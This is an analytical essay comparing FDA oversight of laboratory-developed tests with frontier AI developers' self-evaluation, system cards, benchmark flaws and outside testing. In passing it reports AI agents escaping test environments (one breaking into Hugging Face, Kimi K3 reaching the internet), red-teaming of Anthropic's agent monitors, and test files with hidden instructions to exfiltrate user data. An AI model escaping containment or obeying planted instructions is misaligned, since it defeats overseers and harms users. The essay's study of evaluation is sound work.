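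The judge vacated the whole rule, which cancelled it for everyone, not just for the laboratories that had sued, and sent the matter back to the health secretary. The first stage of the phase-in was still five weeks away, so no laboratory ever had to comply with the rule. There is therefore no evidence of whether it would have made tests better or driven good ones off the market.

### How strong the reasoning is

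The FDA would probably have lost even before *Loper Bright*, because Judge Jordan thought the text was clear, and under *Chevron* a court deferred to an agency only if the text was ambiguous. But another judge applying *Chevron* might have found "similar or related article" ambiguous and felt bound to accept the FDA's reading. After *Loper Bright*, the FDA had to persuade the court that its reading was the best one.

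The textual argument is the strongest part of the ruling. The FDA's position implied that thousands of hospital tests had been unlawful since 1976 and remained in use only because the agency chose not to act. Congress could have intended that, but it would probably have left some sign of it.

The line between objects and services is less clear than the ruling makes it seem. Laboratories often mix their own reagents, and "in vitro reagent" is on the list. The FDA also regulates some medical software as a device, although software is not a physical object in the ordinary sense. In 2016 Congress removed only certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which implies that other kinds can be devices.

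The comparison with X-rays is weaker than the one with surgery. A radiologist normally uses a machine that the FDA has reviewed for making that kind of image, whereas a laboratory can build a test from general-purpose parts that nobody has reviewed for the disease being tested. The FDA noted that laboratories increasingly used instruments and components that suppliers could not legally sell for clinical use. Surgery is closer because surgeons introduce new operations without asking the FDA. But a surgeon treats one patient at a time and can adapt to what the operation reveals, while a laboratory may apply the same procedure and cut-off to every sample.

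The argument from CLIA can also be answered, because two laws can govern the same activity for different reasons, as when a restaurant needs both a food licence and a fire inspection. The FDA distinguished performing tests from designing them, and CMS agreed that CLIA was no substitute for the FDA's system. This is useful evidence of a gap in oversight, but it does not prove that Congress gave the FDA the power to fill it.

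### Single laboratories and national businesses

The FDA wrote in the rule that some companies were calling their tests LDTs even though they did not keep all the work in one laboratory, and it extended the phase-in to those tests too. The judge wrote about laboratory-developed test services in general and did not specify how much of the work must happen in one laboratory.

Suppose a company designs a test at its laboratory in California and also runs it at another in Texas. CLIA generally certifies each site separately, so the test no longer fits the FDA's description of an LDT. By the judge's reasoning, the test probably still counts as a service if the California laboratory sends the Texas one only written instructions. If it also sends bottles of a reagent it mixed for the test, a physical article has crossed a state line, and the FDA has a better claim to regulate at least the bottles.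 The ruling does not settle such cases.

The FDA acted mainly because LDTs had grown into a national business. That is a good reason to want more oversight, but it has little to do with what "device" means, because a service does not become an object when more people buy it. The FDA's own reading of the word didn't depend on the industry's growth either, since a test that was a device in 2024 would also have been one in 1976. Growth could justify a change in how the FDA used its discretion only if the agency already had the power to regulate these tests.

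As a result, whether the FDA can review a test does not depend on the test's risk. The FDA's exceptions had tried to distinguish hospital laboratories, where a doctor can question a result in person, from distant commercial ones, but the ruling frees both from FDA review. The same reasoning may also undo the FDA's older power over tests for declared emergencies. If an in-house test is not a device, it is hard to see what legal basis the agency would have for requiring authorization in the next pandemic, as it did for COVID-19.

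An AI evaluation that a developer runs on its own model is also a procedure, and the developer need not sell it to anyone. Legislators would therefore have the same trouble controlling the quality of such evaluations through a law about evaluation products. But the model itself is usually a product, so a law could require evidence about the model and set standards for that evidence, whoever designed the evaluation. The FDA had no equivalent option, because laboratories test patients' blood or tissue, which are not products.

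### No appeal

Judge Jordan decided who may regulate in-house tests by interpreting two laws, without a trial. The FDA's authority depended on whether LDTs are devices, regardless of how accurate they are. The evidence on accuracy, from the COVID-19 submissions to the SPOT/Dx pilot, was therefore irrelevant to the ruling, so laboratories cannot fairly cite it as evidence that their tests work.

Papagiannopoulos writes that the decision has sweeping implications for laboratories and for the patients and doctors who rely on them. It came from a single trial judge, whose reasoning does not bind other courts. An appeals court could have upheld or reversed the decision with more authority, but the government did not appeal within the 60 days allowed, which ended in late May 2025. By then a new administration was in office, with a stated policy of removing regulations.

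On September 19, 2025, the FDA deleted the ten words about laboratories and restored the older wording, under which diagnostic products are devices. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) called the step "ministerial", meaning that the FDA was only carrying out the court's order. The agency did not ask for public comment or say whether it now agreed with the judge. Any broad new duty for laboratories would have to come from CMS or from Congress, where members introduced another bill in 2026.

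The agency still had to publish an economic analysis of the deletion, so it reversed the figures from 2024 and adjusted them for inflation. On its central estimates, the country would save $1.44 billion a year in costs and lose $3.72 billion a year in benefits, for a net loss of about $2.28 billion a year. The FDA added two caveats that had applied equally when it issued the rule: the ranges for costs and benefits overlapped, so the rule might have done more harm than good, and the analysis did not count any effect on innovation.

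## 2023 to 2026: how AI developers evaluate their own models

In 2023 the leading AI developers began to tie release decisions to the results of their own tests. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. In both documents, the company describes a dangerous ability, sets a level at which a model would need stronger protections, and commits to testing for it. OpenAI has since written that it did this well before any model came close to those levels.

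Easy tests were enough at first, because a model that could not answer textbook questions about viruses could not help anyone design one. Models now do too well on many of these tests for the results to rule out risk. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluation results. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, that it did not run its automated tests of AI research skill on its new model, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it leaves out of its public reports. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier Anthropic card, describes a similar change in the company's policy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on thresholds that a model either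 crosses or doesn't, and more on an overall judgement of risk.

Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 3, the day the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the internal tests and decided which protections were enough.

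### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its September 2026 card. It released the model as Fable 5.1 for the public and as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. One group of tests concerned the CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

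Anyone designing a new biological agent would probably have to design genetic sequences, so Anthropic worked with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on a test of that skill. The model receives a set of sequences of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, each with a number from an experiment, but isn't told what the experiment measured. It has to predict the numbers for a second set and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same challenge since 2018 to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The sequences are unpublished, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

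Anthropic gave the model standard scientific software, a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens, the short chunks of text a model reads and writes. Dyno had told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model made eight attempts.

Dyno then graded the results with the rubric it used for people. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which measures how well the model put the sequences in order:

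*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of sequences and *d* is the difference between a sequence's predicted rank and its true rank. If there were five sequences and the model swapped two neighbours, Σ*d*² would be 2 and *ρ* would be 0.9. A perfect order gives 1, and guessing gives about 0. The design score is the true value of the best sequence the model invented.

Anthropic set two thresholds for notable ability. The model passes the lower one if its average score beats three-quarters of the human participants, and the higher one if that average beats the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both scores, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. It improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, twice the tokens, and a day instead of two hours. A determined attacker could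 also build on earlier attempts, so the two-hour result may understate what the model can do.

Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2. It regards skill at this task as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so a high score does little to show that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic instead relied on experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They reported few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and unrealistic laboratory plans, and none rated the model equal to a world-leading specialist.

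Other evidence in the card could have led someone else to place the model closer to the threshold. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. The experts also mostly tested an earlier version of the model without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final version's. Anthropic kept the extra biological safeguards it had applied to the previous Mythos model.

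| Step | What Anthropic did | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Unpublished RNA data from Dyno | No, only a description is public |
| Model | Final version of Mythos 5.1 | Partly, since vetted users have access |
| Harness | Two hours, a million tokens, standard software | Partly; the limits are public, the full set-up is not |
| Attempts | Eight | Partly; the chart omits any below the median human score |
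| Scoring | Rank correlation and best design, graded by Dyno | The method, but not the grading |
| Threshold | Upper quarter of participants; best participant | Yes |
| Conclusion | Below CB-2 | The reasons, but not what would have changed the answer |

This evaluation had more outside involvement than the typical validation of an in-house medical test, because another company supplied the task and graded the answers. Its weakest step is the last one, deciding whether the result meets the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newer model was also below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

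An evaluation of online influence campaigns in the September card had a similar problem. A version of the model without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between recent models and its targets were simulated. These are good reasons to distrust the score, but the targets were simulated from the start, and Anthropic would presumably have found a low score reassuring.

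### One benchmark, many versions

Developers also run public benchmarks, which anyone can inspect. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real fault that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the fault report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden software tests.

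Every developer started from the same 500 tasks, but they ran the benchmark differently.

| Model | Tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | Apparently no planning tool; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | Extended reasoning; average of 25 trials |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
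| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool; average of 10 trials |

OpenAI kept using its 477 tasks in later releases, while Anthropic changed its method several times and went back to five trials after Opus 4.6.

The missing tasks can change a score only by a limited amount. If a model scores *s* on *n* of *N* tasks, its score on all of them lies between *sn*/*N*, if it would fail every missing task, and (*sn* + *N* − *n*)/*N*, if it would pass every one. A score of 80% on 477 tasks means between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500. For 489 tasks, the range is 78.2% to 80.4%. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, because testers tend to drop tasks that do not run properly on their computers, rather than tasks that their model fails. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for instance, reports that the research group uses the 484 tasks it has validated on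 its own systems. Still, the range for 477 tasks is 4.6 points wide, and the best published score rose by only 6 points in the six months before February 2026.

The number of trials matters less, because averaging over more trials makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it on average. For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the typical random error is at most about 1.8 points with one trial, 0.8 with five and 0.4 with 25.

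Changes to the harness can matter far more. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, its test of unfamiliar puzzles, with one harness and 99% with another. Even routine maintenance can change a ranking. When Anthropic updated its software for a test of practical virology, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models remained far above the human experts' average of 0.221.

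These developers were in effect modifying a test kit without a laboratory's duty to validate the altered version. Their changes were often sensible, and some made the results more reliable, but a developer could still publish its score beside a rival's as though both came from the same test. Outsiders can remove this problem by running every model under the same conditions. The benchmark's maintainers did so in February 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

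### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark

Some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, which a uniform harness would not have fixed. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

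OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task required a new function to be called "get_annotation", a name the instructions did not mention, so an otherwise correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention.

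OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, which left little room for real progress beyond the best published score of 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the task word for word. OpenAI did not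 estimate how much this raised any model's score, but the two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a badly written test that a correct solution written from the instructions alone would fail.

A public AI benchmark may become less valid each time a developer trains a new model on data from the internet. Diagnostic tests do not have this problem, because a melanoma does not change when Roche publishes how its kit works. Replacing a benchmark may not help for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. OpenAI had an interest in these judgements, since it competes on the scores. But it published enough examples from SWE-bench Verified for others to confirm the faults, which few outsiders could have paid to find themselves.

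### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It covers seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, and scores each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

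The gap probably exaggerates the difference in candour. The team searched for outside studies of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Outside studies therefore counted only if they contained an evaluation, while developers' reports counted either way. This difference in selection makes it harder to explain the fall in the developers' own average, from 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, though it recovered to 0.66 in the next. Meta, for example, described its bias tests well for its early models and only vaguely for its latest. In one of ten interviews with developers' staff, someone from a commercial company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

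Reuel and colleagues measured whether developers reported evaluations, not the quality of those evaluations, and they left out dangers such as biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and listed what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the list to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse.

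OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-described benchmark. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet for every benchmark. No company printed a sample question, described in full how it had got the best performance from its model, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The companies wrote these reports before the criteria existed. Two of the people who applied the criteria had helped to write them, although they sent their findings to the companies for comment.

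Some missing details change what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of older Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest progress. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken one of the tests in a harder format.

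An easier test format hid a real difference between OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1, on the virology test. OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer from a list and reported that both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. When it tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI ran the test, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI meant to hide the difference. However, a developer that wanted to hide an increase in risk could do so by choosing an easier format.

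Claims about safeguards are no easier to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of a developer that claims its model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers. To judge the claim, a reader would need the list of tricks, the grading rules and the exact version of the model. A 99% refusal rate would be unimpressive if the list contained only old, well-known tricks. Developers typically withhold the tricks and omit the grading rules.

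### The case for in-house evaluation

Developers have good reasons to test their own models, and several resemble the reasons hospitals gave for building their own tests. The simplest is that dangerous abilities should be found before release, when only the developer has the model. Anthropic tests versions from several points in training. Some have had their safety training removed, because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Giving many outsiders access to such a version would increase the risk of theft or misuse.

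Some test material also has to stay secret. A good set of questions about making weapons could help someone make one, and publishing a test's answers can make its results less reliable, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside checking, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Yet developers could publish more than they do. Reed and colleagues note that even one sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would help readers judge how hard a test is and what it measures. Proficiency testing also uses secret samples, but the organizer holds them, not the laboratory being graded.

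Speed is an even stronger argument for in-house evaluation of AI than it was for in-house diagnostic tests. On November 9, 69 days after the system card for the model in the worked example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that model's successor. Even a 90-day review, like the FDA's for a 510(k), would have ended after the model had been replaced. But haste also affects developers' own evaluations. Reed and colleagues note that companies sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release, and their criteria include how long staff had to interpret the results.

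Developers also know how to get the best performance from their models. An outsider with a poor harness could easily conclude that a dangerous model was harmless, as the two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. But a developer has less reason to use this knowledge when it tests for danger, because a higher score on a weapons test may mean more safeguards and a later release, whereas a higher coding score helps to sell the model. This doesn't mean that developers hold back. OpenAI itself announced Astra's possible Critical rating, and a reputation for powerful hacking skills may attract some customers. Readers could look for bias by comparing the time, tools and number of attempts that a developer allows in each kind of test, but only if it publishes them for both.

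## 2024 to 2026: outside testing and standardized evaluation of AI

Someone who doubts a developer's score can test the model again, inspect the company, or examine the evaluation behind the score. From 2024 to 2026, governments and nonprofit groups retested many models and began to inspect companies, but they rarely examined developers' evaluations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly distinguishes testing, which produces evidence about what a model does, from audits and certification, which check a claim, the person making it or the assessor. A new test may contradict the developer's score without revealing what was wrong with it, and a company may pass an audit while still using a bad evaluation.

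### Outsiders who test the model

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help, do similar work.

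CAISI often tests models before release, but a developer that dislikes the result can release the model anyway. CAISI also gathers its own evidence, whereas an FDA premarket reviewer examines the manufacturer's evidence and can keep the product off the market. A closer medical equivalent to CAISI is a second laboratory that tests the same patient's sample by its own method. If the two laboratories disagree, someone still has to find out which method is wrong.

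In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network, which involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts.

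The institutes reported that the simulated network had no defenders and that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking skill was less certain than those for other models because it rested on a single benchmark. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes did not report on any test that Moonshot had run itself.

Outsiders may not always see such results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment appeared three weeks later, so any pause was incomplete. But in an August letter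 to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and that it had lost two directors since April. Officials can still use unpublished evaluations, but nobody else can compare them with the developer's figures.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10% of the problems.

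Epoch AI offered several possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or given the model more computing time, and the two tests used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. An OpenAI employee also said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, so it differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December.

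The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A quarter of the 180 older problems is 45. If the larger set kept all 180, a model that solved only those 45 would still score 15.5%. Most of the remaining difference presumably came from the model, the harness or the computing time. Both scores may therefore have been correct, but they came from different models and procedures. Customers needed the lower figure because it described the model they could use.

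### Three institutes and one model

An outside evaluator's score can also be wrong. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes this exercise, which is the closest that AI evaluators have come to proficiency testing.

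One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five points. When they shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than three-fifths of the errors in Singapore's first run therefore came from the test set-up.

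Meta had reported 96.8%. If Singapore had published its first result, readers might have concluded that Meta had inflated its score by seven points.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. They scored the answers with a measure called F1,

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* (precision) is the share of what the model gives that is correct, and *R* (recall) is the share of the correct answer that it gives. The American team spent extra time on its instructions and let the model reason before answering, and got 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3, both with basic instructions and no reasoning. This time there was no fault to repair. Three reasonable ways of running one benchmark gave results more than nine points apart.

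A proficiency organizer knows what is in each sample, but nobody knew Llama's true ability, so the institutes could have agreed because they made the same mistake. They also helped one another find faults during the exercise, whereas American laboratories are not allowed to discuss their proficiency samples with one another until the deadline for results has passed. The institutes learned more by cooperating, but the final scores do not show how accurate each would have been alone.

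### Later joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held a second exercise in February 2025, covering several languages and cybersecurity. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that experts in those languages found errors in the automated grading.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, which the participants translated from English into eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was harmless but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone and the other institutes mostly helped with translation and grading, so the exercise provided more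 evidence about grading than about differences between institutes. In a separate cybersecurity part, three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The UK AI Security Institute reports that the better of the two agents reached a pass rate of about 57% in its best language. The highest pass rates, for a few combinations of model and type of risk, were about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which used conversations. The institute warns that the two exercises used different models and topics, so the lower rates may not mean that safety declined. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in one group of tasks, if it could not operate its tools, so it could get a low safety score without harming anyone.

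The comparison between human and AI graders was also imperfect. Two models first judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and the human graders could see those verdicts, which probably made them agree with the models more often than if they had graded independently.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The institutes have held three exercises in all, and no developer had to take part, whereas clinical laboratories in the listed fields must take part in regular proficiency testing.

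### Inspectors inside the company

Outside testers normally have the same kind of access to a model as a customer, so they cannot see how the company manages it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such assessments.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so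 much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These visits resemble laboratory inspections and have some of the same limits. Inspectors may not see everything that matters, as happened at Theranos. A laboratory must admit inspectors to keep its certificate, but Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily. The heads of both companies have since promised further embedded assessments, and the head of Anthropic has committed to a continuing arrangement.

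METR's work at Anthropic is also a rare example of outsiders testing a developer's own instrument, in this case its monitors. A monitor is much like a diagnostic test, because it examines an agent's activity and reports whether something is wrong. METR looked for false negatives, meaning harmful activity that the monitors would miss. Nobody has published a comparable inspection of the capability tests in a system card.

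### A kit for AI safety

AILuminate comes closest to a test kit. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published the first full version in December 2024. The test sends a system about 12,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. A group of specially trained models judges whether each response is safe, and the system receives one of five grades. Developers can practise on a similar set of public prompts but never see the official ones, so their models are less likely to have memorized the answers.

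Most grades depend on how a system compares with two reference models, but the top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of its responses be unsafe, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. If the judging models wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses, a system that gave only safe responses would appear to have given about 60 unsafe ones. False positives cause the same problem in prenatal screening for rare disorders.

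A developer that runs AILuminate unchanged doesn't choose the prompts, judges or cut-offs, so it has much less freedom than with an in-house evaluation. But no regulator reviewed the benchmark before MLCommons began issuing grades, and the consortium's members include companies whose models it grades. AILuminate also measures only how a system responds to harmful requests and doesn't measure how much a determined expert could achieve with the model's help.

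### Written standards

Other bodies have published instructions for testing instead of a finished test. In July 2026 the international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed *Best Practice*, its first guide for outside evaluators. The guide builds on a NIST draft called AI 800-2. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, read the benchmark's questions, and consider whether models have already been exposed to the answers. If software does the grading, it tells them to compare the software's grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

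The guide also deals with the kind of disagreement that arose over SQuAD2.0. It recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way. They may vary the instructions to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. They should hold the instructions constant to learn how a particular prompt affects different models. Either way, they should record any change and its effect on the results.

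Much of this resembles what CLIA requires of a laboratory that establishes its own test. But no inspectors enforce the guide, and it covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the result, and interpretation was the weakest step in Anthropic's test of biological design. It also excludes tests of safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, both of which matter in release decisions. The network plans to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

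A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not its models' scores. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that existing international standards for software testing and machine learning concentrate on procedure and offer little detail on what performance is acceptable. CLIA also offers little detail on this for in-house tests. This is reasonable because an error rate that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another. For the most advanced models, the developer usually decides what level is acceptable.

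### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena was designed to be hard for developers to influence. A user asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the chance that model A beats model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time. The developer neither writes the questions nor judges the answers.

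*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could enter several private versions of a model in Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Suppose all 27 had been equally good, and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points. The highest rating would, on average, have been about 20 points too high, even if every vote were honest. The limits on repeat runs in proficiency testing guard against the same problem.

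The site's operators replied that the effect is small, because new votes keep correcting a model's rating after its release. New votes can correct a rating that was high by luck, but not if the developer releases a different model from the one that was rated. Meta advertised a second-place rating for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later entered the ranking in about 32nd place.

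An outside test can also fail if the model escapes the test environment. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped from an outside tester's environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. A model that can reach the internet may be able to look up answers, so its score could overstate its ability.

### The European and Illinois rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. There are exceptions, including one for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

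The code also contains the closest thing in these rules to a validation requirement. The international network's guide notes that a developer's evaluations must have internal validity (the result is sound under the test's own conditions), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. This goes further than CLIA, which does not require evidence of clinical validity. External evaluators test the model, but the clause does not require them to check whether the developer's own tests meet that standard.

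Charnock and colleagues also list an Illinois measure, SB 315, among regulatory requirements for outside assessment. Its text requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the section that contains this requirement. This is closer to laboratory inspection than to premarket review, because an auditor could confirm that a company had run every test it promised without finding out whether any of them worked.

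### The executive order of June 2026

Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" before President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). But agencies may not interpret the signed order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under the order, agencies develop a secret benchmark for hacking ability, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a covered model to selected partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

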